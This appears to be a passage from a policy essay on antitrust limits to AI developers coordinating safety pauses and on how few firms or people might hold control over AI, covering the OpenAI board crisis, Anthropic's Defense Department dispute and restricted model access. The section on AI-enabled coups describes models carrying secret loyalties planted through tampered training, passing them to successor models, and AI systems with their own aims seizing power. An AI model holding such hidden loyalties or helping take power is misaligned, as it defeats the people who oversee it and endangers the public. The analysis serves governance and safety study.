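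A pause might also be illegal under the rule of reason, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless designs and endanger the public, a fear that also underlies much of the debate about human oversight. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court observed that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also cause serious harm, so an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the Act. It left Congress, rather than an industry's own members, to decide whether competition in that industry was too dangerous.

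Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing. But a company that relied on this and was wrong could owe private plaintiffs three times their losses. If a court found that a slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $5 each a month for six months, the losses would be $300 million and the award $900 million.

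Informal support from the government would not remove this risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their joint buying programme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court said that only approval in the form Congress had set could protect them. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, can promise not to sue, but customers and state attorneys general can still do so. A waiver that covered private lawsuits would therefore need to be based on an act of Congress.

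### Sharing warnings, sharing tests and agreeing on dates

"Safety cooperation" covers activities with very different legal risks:

| What developers do together | Example | Existing protection | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share threat data | One warns the others of a new attack on its models | 2014 policy statement and 2015 law, for cyber threats | Low |
| Agree on tests | All use the same test for whether a model can escape its test environment | Rule of reason and lower damages for joint research | Moderate |
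| Agree on pace or dates | None trains a larger model before March | None | High |

In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that companies exchanging technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to violate antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement concerns technical material such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, rather than prices, output or business plans. The statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of AI development or the timing of releases. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead sees some merit in applying this exemption to AI safety research, but considers its application uncertain enough to need a new law.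 For example, a warning that a model deceives its developers may not count as cyber threat information.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research, which could include developing and running safety tests. It guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. The Act could therefore protect developers who design a test together, but not an agreement among them to withhold any model that fails it.

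Companies can also use a common test against competitors. In the newsletter article *The "Safety" Cartel*, aicentral warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. Companies have used safety standards this way for other products. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a national fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, and the association rejected plastic by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to such conduct.

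Companies can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter saying whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. A favorable letter makes a federal lawsuit less likely but doesn't bind private plaintiffs. The department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacements in February 2026. According to aicentral, they had issued none by July.

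An agreement on pace carries the most legal risk, though how much depends on its design. Felstead's June article examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, but there is little assurance that any of them will. If they all sign one contract, a court may condemn it as a plain restriction of output. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, although a company must still stop work on its own product when another company's similar model fails a test.

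Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause work would also prove an illegal agreement. A written commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for breaking the rules give developers more confidence in one another, but they also help a plaintiff show that the developers agreed to restrict output.

### Who wanted an exemption

Felstead proposes that Congress amend the joint research law to permit limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk. Each limit would respond to a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and would be public, temporary and open to review. He thinks legal uncertainty already discourages useful work. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, possibly because they feared attention from antitrust regulators, though they may also have wanted to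 protect trade secrets.

Current and former officials of both parties replied that safety work needs no exemption. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, said that existing laws deal with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, and that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited any developer with a concern to come and discuss it. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller agreed in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

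OpenAI took a similar position. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not think it needed a waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the talks appeared to be about safety cooperation rather than a wider agreement to slow or stop development. If so, Lehane and Amodei do not contradict each other. Developers can exchange warnings and safety methods under existing law if they are careful, but no official promised that they could agree on how fast to train.

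Other critics objected to what an exemption would do to the market. According to Mondaq, the FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that it would protect established firms from new competitors. Some smaller technology companies shared his worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Ferguson doesn't oppose every form of legal reassurance, however, since he objected to the withdrawal of the collaboration guidelines in 2024. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

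The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the familiar objection that such rules would favour large developers, and also questions whether the evaluators would be independent. METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies. But the article points out that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract of that size could give Accenture the same conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies had before 2008.

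In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. According to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of them rejected a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned of the "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another said that officials who weighed safety against competition might violate the *Professional Engineers* ruling and would lack the expertise to do it. A third rejected an exemption and preferred direct regulation of AI, saying that developers had shown that their incentives do not lead them to protect the public. The Chamber's summary does not name the contributors or give exact numbers.

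### The Banks–Schiff bill and the White House accord

Congress considered a much narrower exemption than a pause would need. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Bloomberg reported in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable. Companies already have some protection when they share information about cyber threats, and the proposal would extend similar protection to other dangers from AI. As Bloomberg describes it, the bill would not let companies agree on a common pace.

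On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures raise little antitrust risk because a company can adopt them all without promising its rivals anything about its products. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and under the *Socony-Vacuum* ruling, the president's support does not by itself exempt an industry agreement from antitrust law.

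In his November essay, Amodei noted that the accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, and that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators of its own. He now described coordination as a joint effort by democratic governments and industry, and he outlined a law instead of a waiver. The law has five elements, which Zvi notes Amodei presents as a minimum: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. A law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same binding rule aren't conspiring with each other by doing so.

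### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They seek to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

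According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* built their case from public statements and press reports, without any leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he knew coordination might be illegal, and that Altman showed intent two days later when he said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they may not need to, because a sincere fear of competition is not a defence.

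Asking for a waiver is not itself illegal. In a 1961 case about railroads lobbying to restrict trucking, the Supreme Court ruled that competitors may lobby together even for laws that harm their rivals. Judges can still let plaintiffs use such lobbying as evidence of the companies' intent.

The plaintiffs' harder task is to show that an agreement to slow down existed. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), alleging that competitors behaved alike has not been enough. Altman's firmest promise concerned outside evaluators, who need not delay anything, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all. New models also kept appearing that autumn, so subscribers may struggle to prove they received less for their money. However, evidence of a joint schedule from the private talks Lehane mentioned would make the case much stronger. The lawsuit may discourage cooperation even before any judgment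 by giving companies a reason to speak less openly about safety.

### What an agreement would change for each developer

The economic case for a joint slowdown rests on the penalty that a developer pays for being careful alone. Suppose two developers have each finished a model and can either release it at once or wait three months to test it. If both do the same, each earns $10 billion. If only one waits, it earns $6 billion and its rival earns $13 billion. Each untested release also carries a 10% chance of an accident that costs each developer $10 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion apiece. One developer's expected profit, in billions of dollars, is then:

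| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 10 | 5 |
| It releases | 12 | 8 |

Each developer earns more by releasing at once, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and earn 8, although both would earn 10 if they waited. An agreement that both keep removes the penalty for caution. If an accident also cost the public $100 billion, the agreement would help other people even more, because it would reduce the expected public loss by $20 billion, though customers would have to wait three months for a better model.

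Anthropic's statements follow this logic. According to Felstead, the company wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all developers to pause for six months, and none did.

Each member of an agreement can still gain by breaking it. In the example, a developer that secretly releases while its rival waits gains $2 billion. If evaluators catch half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed $4 billion to deter a breach. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so without an exemption the rival could not sue to collect the penalty.

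Members might keep the agreement without a penalty if they expected to deal with each other again. Let G be the one-off gain from cheating and L the loss in each later round once the agreement has collapsed. A developer stays honest if the value it places today on a dollar in the next round is at least

G/(G + L).

When G and L are both $2 billion, a developer has to value a dollar in the next round at 50 cents or more today. But a secret training run is harder to detect than a public release, and it could create a lasting lead if AI helps to build better AI. If G rises to $18 billion and L stays at $2 billion, the developer has to value that dollar at 90 cents or more. A developer that expects the race to end within a generation or two of models has little reason to care about later rounds, so the agreement is weakest when developers think the most is at stake.

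Companies outside the agreement gain customers while its members wait. In the example, waiting raises each member's profit from $8 billion to $10 billion, so the members do better without the agreement if each loses more than $2 billion in sales to an outsider. The outsider's releases also remain as dangerous as before.

American developers worry most about Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 analysis, argues that these companies would gain less from an American slowdown than people assume. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American developers kept new models private for another six months, Chinese companies would have older models to copy, and the gap might stay the same or widen. Limits on computing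 or on the use of AI for research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are about companies that disclose little, and they concern only the lead in technology, so companies outside the slowdown could still win customers during it.

An agreement to slow down can be profitable without making anyone safer. If releasing models less often saved each of two developers $3 billion in training costs, both would want the delay even if no accident was possible, and their customers would gain nothing from it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the companies' enthusiasm whether an agreement protects the public.

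### How European carmakers agreed not to clean better

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage lungs. Carmakers can remove most of these gases by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust, and using more of it can make a car's exhaust cleaner. But using more AdBlue requires a larger tank, which takes up space, or more frequent refills, which annoy drivers.

Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss this technology. In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, found that between 2009 and 2014 the companies had used the meetings to coordinate tank sizes, refill distances and expected AdBlue consumption. It also found that they had assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology made this possible. All three companies admitted taking part.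 The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

The carmakers' agreement removed the risk that one of them would advertise a cleaner car and force the others to spend more. It did not fix prices, and each carmaker could still claim to meet the legal standard. AI developers could do the same with human oversight. If they agreed that two weeks of testing by ten people was enough, a developer that had planned three months could save money without fear of looking careless by comparison. Competition sometimes pushes firms to do more for safety, as it may have done when airline passengers could avoid a company after a crash, and an agreement can remove that pressure.

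The Commission accepted some of the engineers' joint work. It told the companies that they could standardise the filler opening of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for AdBlue and jointly develop software for dosing it, none of which limited how clean a car could be.

The opposite danger is that officials may use competition law against firms that want to do more than the government requires. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen each agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government was planning. The US Department of Justice investigated whether the companies had made an illegal agreement with one another, and closed the case in early 2020 without taking action. Each company had made its commitment to a public authority, which is easier to defend than a promise to a competitor.

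### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

A safety agreement should set a minimum and leave every member free to exceed it. The carmakers' arrangement failed this test because its purpose was to stop anyone from doing better. A common pause is harder to classify because it limits what members may sell, and so prevents a developer from competing by releasing a well-tested model early. The pause should therefore depend on a measured danger rather than a date. If members agree not to release any model that can break out of its test environment, a developer can still compete by solving that problem sooner. It would gain nothing from doing so if they had agreed to release nothing before June.

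Members should also learn as little as possible about each other's business. An evaluator needs to know how much computing power a developer uses and when its next training run begins, but rivals with the same information could adjust their prices and release dates. Mondaq advises companies to limit such exchanges and keep making their own commercial decisions. Evaluators could report to a public authority, which would tell the other members only whether each developer had complied. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that secrecy could also make developers more careful.

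New companies must be able to sell as soon as they pass the same test as large developers. Large developers should not write or administer that test alone, because they could use it to keep out competitors, as the makers of steel conduit did. A common fund like the one in Anthropic's framework could pay the evaluators.

The Defense Production Act, an older law, attaches such conditions to an antitrust exemption. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives those that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. Before an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep records, and each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. Federal officials used the law in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the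 COVID-19 pandemic. Congress wrote it mainly to expand supply, so it may not fit a slowdown, but a new exemption could copy its safeguards.

Someone must also decide when a pause begins and ends. If the participating developers vote, those whose next model is ready will want to resume and those whose model is late will want to wait, whatever the tests show. A public agency would not have this conflict of interest, but it would need staff who can judge the evaluators' findings without relying on the developers to explain them.

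## When a few firms hold the human control

An AI system can stay under human control while almost nobody has any say in what it does. If one executive directed a model that ran a country's hospitals, tax office and police, a human would be in charge, but everyone else would be nearly as powerless as if the model ran itself. Sheltering a few developers from competition might prevent the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe but still leave control with very few people.

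How narrow the control is depends on how many people can direct or stop the system, how they got that position and who can remove them. An officer may have sole command of a fleet of armed drones and still answer to an elected minister who can dismiss her the same day. But if a chief executive appoints all twelve members of a safety committee and can replace them, the chief executive alone is in control.

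### Why replacing staff with AI makes a coup easier

Seizing power illegally has always required the help of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Suppose a plan needs 20 officials, any of whom could wreck it by disobeying or warning the press, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If AI systems that always obey take over 17 of the posts, the chance drops to 14%. These figures assume the officials decide independently. If they would all act alike, the chance is 5% with or without the AI systems.

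Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors. Singular loyalty means the AI systems that replace soldiers and officials obey the head of an institution rather than the law. Secret loyalty means a model seems to serve its users but serves whoever tampered with its training. It could pass this loyalty on to later models if it helps build them. Exclusive access means a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has, as a company's leaders might before they release a new model.

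### Does the danger depend on a large lead?

Exclusive access is dangerous mainly when everyone else is far behind. The leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, so a company that used its newest model to attack government computers would soon face defenders with similar models. But a lead of a few months could come to matter more. If AI made research five times as fast for all developers, a four-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at today's pace.

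A person whose AI systems were loyal only to them could seize power even if other developers had equally good AI. A president who replaced the army with obedient machines would only have to overpower the country's own citizens, who would have no army to defend them. Foreign rivals with comparable AI might deter an invasion, but they would do little to protect protesters in the capital.

The harm a model's secret loyalty can do depends more on the model's market share than on its technical superiority. If one company's model does the work of 80% of government departments, a hidden loyalty in it reaches all of them, but only a fifth of them if five companies divide the work equally. Competition therefore limits the damage from any one model, though it may also rush companies into skipping tests that could reveal the tampering.

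A successful coup might not leave the new rulers in control for long. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter suggests that a country far enough ahead to suffer such a coup could probably soon end the international AI race too, but concedes that this would not hold if the race is tight. The new rulers would then keep developing AI under pressure from abroad. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion adds that people who attempt such a coup must trust AI to carry it out and cannot easily use other people to control it. This would make it easier for AI systems with their own aims to take power. If so, human control may be most likely to fail when very few people hold it.

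### OpenAI's board against its staff and investors

In November 2023, a few members of the nonprofit board of OpenAI, a leading AI developer, tried to use their formal control over the organisation. The board governed all of OpenAI, including the for-profit subsidiary that sold its models. According to OpenAI (2023), most directors were independent, and the independent directors held no shares. Tasha McCauley, one of them, later testified that the organisation had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports.

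On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to all its employees. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

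OpenAI's board took Altman back five days after voting 4–0 to dismiss him. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was one of the four who voted to dismiss him, and had written a report accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever testified that he changed his mind because he feared the turmoil would destroy the company, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

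Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding Altman's return and said the company had been trying to stabilise OpenAI while planning to hire its staff if necessary. A lawyer for Elon Musk, who was suing both companies, said Nadella was instrumental in reinstating Altman and choosing a new board (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* gives both accounts). Whatever Nadella intended, his offer made the employees' threat to leave believable because they could leave OpenAI and work at Microsoft.

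Four OpenAI directors had the formal power to remove the chief executive, and no shareholder could remove the directors. But they depended on employees who could leave and on an investor that supplied the computing. Most of those employees represented the public no better than the directors did, and many had a financial interest in the outcome because they had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

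The threat to leave is also the kind of refusal that Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to remove. In this case, it protected an executive from the board that was supposed to oversee him. If AI systems had done most of OpenAI's work, the board might have dismissed Altman and carried on, or Altman might have ignored the board if he had controlled access to the computers.

The episode is weaker evidence that investors will overrule a decision about safety. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by a committee of the new board, found that the old board dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the directors had the right to dismiss him, but his conduct did not require it. They also acted without a full inquiry and without warning important partners. They might have prevailed if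 they had prepared Microsoft and the staff.

They also lacked reliable information. McCauley said the structure worked only if executives kept the board informed, and that she and her colleagues had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". RTÉ reports that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for them. A board can exercise little independent judgement if it learns about the company mainly from its chief executive.

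### What remains of the nonprofit's control

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general reviewed the plan for more than a year. She sought to keep the nonprofit in control and to prevent the pursuit of profit from diluting the safety mission, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. She accepted a revised version in October 2025.

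OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control" and owns a stake worth about $130 billion. *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, a forum post, says that the nonprofit appoints every director of the for-profit company and that a safety commission can veto the release of any model. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen calls the control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

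The nonprofit's financial stake in OpenAI may further weaken its control of the company. The independent directors of 2023 had no shares, but their successors oversee a charity whose wealth depends on the company they may have to restrain. By May 2026 an OpenAI lawyer put the nonprofit's stake at $200 billion. If stopping a dangerous model reduced the company's value by a tenth, the nonprofit would lose $20 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases.

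Microsoft has gained influence too. Nadella testified that Microsoft now owns more of the business than the nonprofit does, and that its contracts let it take part in "major decisions" that affect how it sells OpenAI's technology. The jury in Musk's lawsuit found that he had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

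### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute in early 2026 raised the opposite problem, in which a private company restricted what an elected government could do with AI. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the US Defense Department under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted terms that allowed every lawful use.

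Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of defence work, or to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

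The department said it had no interest in illegal surveillance and already had rules for autonomous weapons. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military may carry out. Commanders answer to a president whom voters can remove and to a Congress that controls the budget, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that can forbid two uses now could forbid more later, perhaps during a war.

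In a statement the day before the deadline, Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He also said that AI could combine scattered, legally available records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which the law had not foreseen. A promise to obey the law would therefore offer little protection against such surveillance.

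The government is more accountable than Anthropic in most respects. Its claim to control AI is weaker for domestic surveillance, because officials could use surveillance to intimidate the journalists, opponents and voters who are supposed to hold them to account. Davidson and his co-authors include heads of state among the people who might use AI to seize power. A democracy has some reason to protect a supplier that refuses to help, as it does an officer who refuses an order, though neither should control the army.

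Competition limited Anthropic's power in this dispute because the department could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic refused. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract allowed all lawful uses, and critics doubted that its limits were as firm as Anthropic's. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its refusal would have had far more effect, whether good or bad.

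The government changed suppliers, and its designation also threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures and found that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Access to the courts gave Anthropic some protection that did not depend on its market share.

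### Who may use Mythos Preview

While Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview, it gave selected organisations access from April 2026 through Project Glasswing. The members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix security flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

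The case for restricting access is that it gives software makers time to fix flaws before attackers get the model. A model can find a flaw in an hour, but the software's maker may need weeks to write a fix and get customers to install it. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can exploit the flaw during those weeks. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute support Anthropic's claim that the danger was real. The institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

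Critics saw a group of powerful companies sharing a product that their competitors could not buy. A bank outside the programme had to wait for protection that JPMorgan Chase already had, and a small security firm could not offer its customers the tests that members could. According to aicentral, an April analysis in ProMarket argued that the programme might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and noted that AI companies had previously exaggerated security risks to justify restricting their models. The British tests weaken the charge of exaggeration, but they do not show that Anthropic chose the right members.

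Restricting access to a dangerous model keeps it away from most attackers but leaves it in the hands of a few organisations. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post, argues that Mythos reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption, but treats Glasswing as a useful response. A group that once needed 50 skilled hackers might manage with five people and the model. Anthropic decided who got access, and an excluded hospital or foreign government had nobody to appeal to.

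Who controls the list of members and how long the restriction lasts matter more than the number of members. Including the Linux Foundation helped many people outside the programme, because anyone can use the software it repairs. An independent body could choose members by how many people depend on their systems, give outsiders a right to appeal, and widen access once repairs are in place.

### Few developers or many

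A small number of developers is easier to supervise. If each needs 20 full-time outside evaluators, four developers need 80 and 40 developers need 800, and few people have the skills to do the evaluations. Agreements between developers are also easier, because four companies form only six pairs that must trust each other, while 20 form 190. A company with a valuable licence also has more to lose from an accident.

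Supporters of competition reply that these benefits depend on a government that will act against the companies. Makris and Lubinski trace this concern to Adam Smith and to the Ordoliberals, German thinkers who concluded from the collapse of the Weimar Republic that concentrated economic power can capture public institutions. In their view, competition protects political freedom as well as low prices. Makris and Lubinski give the example of Uber, which responded to a cap on its vehicles proposed by New York's mayor by adding an app feature that let users send objections to city officials. An AI developer could have much more political influence if most voters asked its model for advice.

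When there are several developers, it is also easier to leave or criticise one of them. A researcher who objects to an employer's conduct can find similar work elsewhere, and a customer can switch. If only one company hires people to train frontier models, a researcher who speaks out against it can lose the chance to do that work.

Makris and Lubinski write about large technology platforms in general, and they accept that competition policy should not sacrifice the benefits of scale for weakly supported democratic gains. A more serious argument for having few AI developers is that a single careless or malicious company may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The table shows both dangers when each developer independently has a 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who would misuse its models.

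| Number of equal developers | Chance that at least one is captured | Chance that a majority is captured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |

If a single captured developer could release a deadly virus, having five developers instead of one raises the risk about fourfold. But having five cuts the risk of someone seizing a country by more than 90% if that requires control of most of the country's AI. The best number of developers therefore depends on which danger is greater and on whether the remaining developers could stop the captured one. They might help repair software after a cyberattack, but they could not take back a virus that had already been released.

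The table also assumes that developers can fail separately. According to aicentral, Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet have recorded large gains from their AI investments, including Amazon's in Anthropic. A government can also pressure every developer in its territory. If there is a 5% chance that a common investor or government captures all the developers at once, the risk of a captured majority is at least 5%, however many companies there are.

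Neither side can settle the matter by counting companies, because a single developer can divide control among many people, and five developers can each be run by a founder who answers to no one. A government that protects a few developers from competition to preserve human oversight of their AI can require them to share control in return.

### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could read internal messages, watch training runs and ask engineers what a test had really found. An inspector who visits twice a year sees mainly what the company has prepared. Embedded evaluators could also look for secret loyalties more easily, since they could examine the training data and find out who had changed it.

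Microsoft's commercial arrangement with OpenAI shows that outsiders can work inside an AI developer on a large scale. Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft obtained the right to embed 20 full-time employees at OpenAI and will later be entitled to one for every ten OpenAI employees, which would be 500 at a company of 5,000. A government could ask for similar access to protect the public, since an investor has already secured it to protect its business.

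Microsoft's employees answer to Microsoft. Safety evaluators would need to be independent and rotated, as nuclear inspectors are, and have the right to report a danger without the developer's permission. Even then, evaluators can only observe and report. In 2023 they would have told OpenAI's board more than Altman did, but they could not have made the staff accept the board's decision to fire him.

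### Dividing the power to act

Multi-party approval requires several people to agree before a company takes a dangerous step, much as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. For AI, such steps might include changing what a model is trained to value, giving someone unrestricted access to an unreleased model, or turning off the logs of how people use a model. If three of five officials must approve, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to misuse the power, the chance that at least three are willing is 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single official.

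Stopping a system should take fewer people than starting one. A company could let any one of the five officials pause a training run for 48 hours, and require three to extend the pause. This would lead to some unnecessary pauses, but it would let one careful person act before the others had agreed.

The protection disappears if the chief executive selects all five officials for their loyalty, so some of them should come from outside the company. The technical controls must also enforce the rule, because an engineer who can copy the model onto another computer can use it without anyone's approval.

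Public seats on the board would give outsiders a formal say, but Volkswagen's case shows that such seats don't always prevent misconduct. Employees' representatives hold half of the seats on its supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony, which has 20% of the votes, appoints two more members. Volkswagen still took part in the AdBlue agreement and installed software in millions of cars to cheat emissions tests. Workers and the state both wanted the company to sell cars and protect jobs, which gave them little reason to question its emissions.

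Public directors of an AI company could have a similar conflict if the government relied on the company's taxes or military systems. Legislatures could choose some of them, with members from the opposition as well as the governing party, and patients, workers or local authorities could choose others. Without their own staff and direct contact with the evaluators, they would depend on executives as much as OpenAI's directors did. They should also explain their dissents publicly, so that replacing them has consequences for the company.

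### Rules that bind the model

If AI replaces the people who might refuse an illegal order, developers can train it to refuse too. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's says that Claude should not help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A rule like this could restore part of the check that Soviet soldiers provided in 1991. Because the rule is public, outsiders can test whether the model follows it.

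A model that refuses its owner's orders is also harder for its owner to control. It might mistake a lawful emergency for a coup, or be deceived into obstructing an elected government. A rule that allows refusal is safer if it only lets the model decline to take part. A clerk can block an unlawful order by refusing to sign it, without acting against the minister who gave it. A model that declines should likewise leave people free to correct it or switch it off.

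Published rules also cover only the models the developer applies them to. Anthropic says its document governs its general-purpose Claude models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A model built for an army or a company's own research may matter more for a coup than a public chatbot. Evaluators would have to check those models too, and governments could publish the main limits on military models without revealing how the models work.

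### Shelters that expire

Protection that made sense when a technology was new can remain after the reason for it has gone, and the firms that profit from it will lobby to keep it, as some utilities have done. If the protection has an end date, those firms must justify a renewal. A programme like Glasswing could open to all qualified defenders after 90 days unless an independent body found that important repairs were unfinished. A licence that limits the number of developers could expire after five years.

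A licence that expires is also worth less to its holder, so it does less to discourage risk-taking. In the earlier banking example, a permanent charter was worth 80, more than the 50 needed to deter a gamble. A five-year licence with the same rent is worth only about 30. But if a careful developer has a 90% chance of renewal every five years, the licence is worth about 69, which is enough. The regulator would have to base renewal on the developer's safety record and on how widely the developer had shared control, and publish its reasons.

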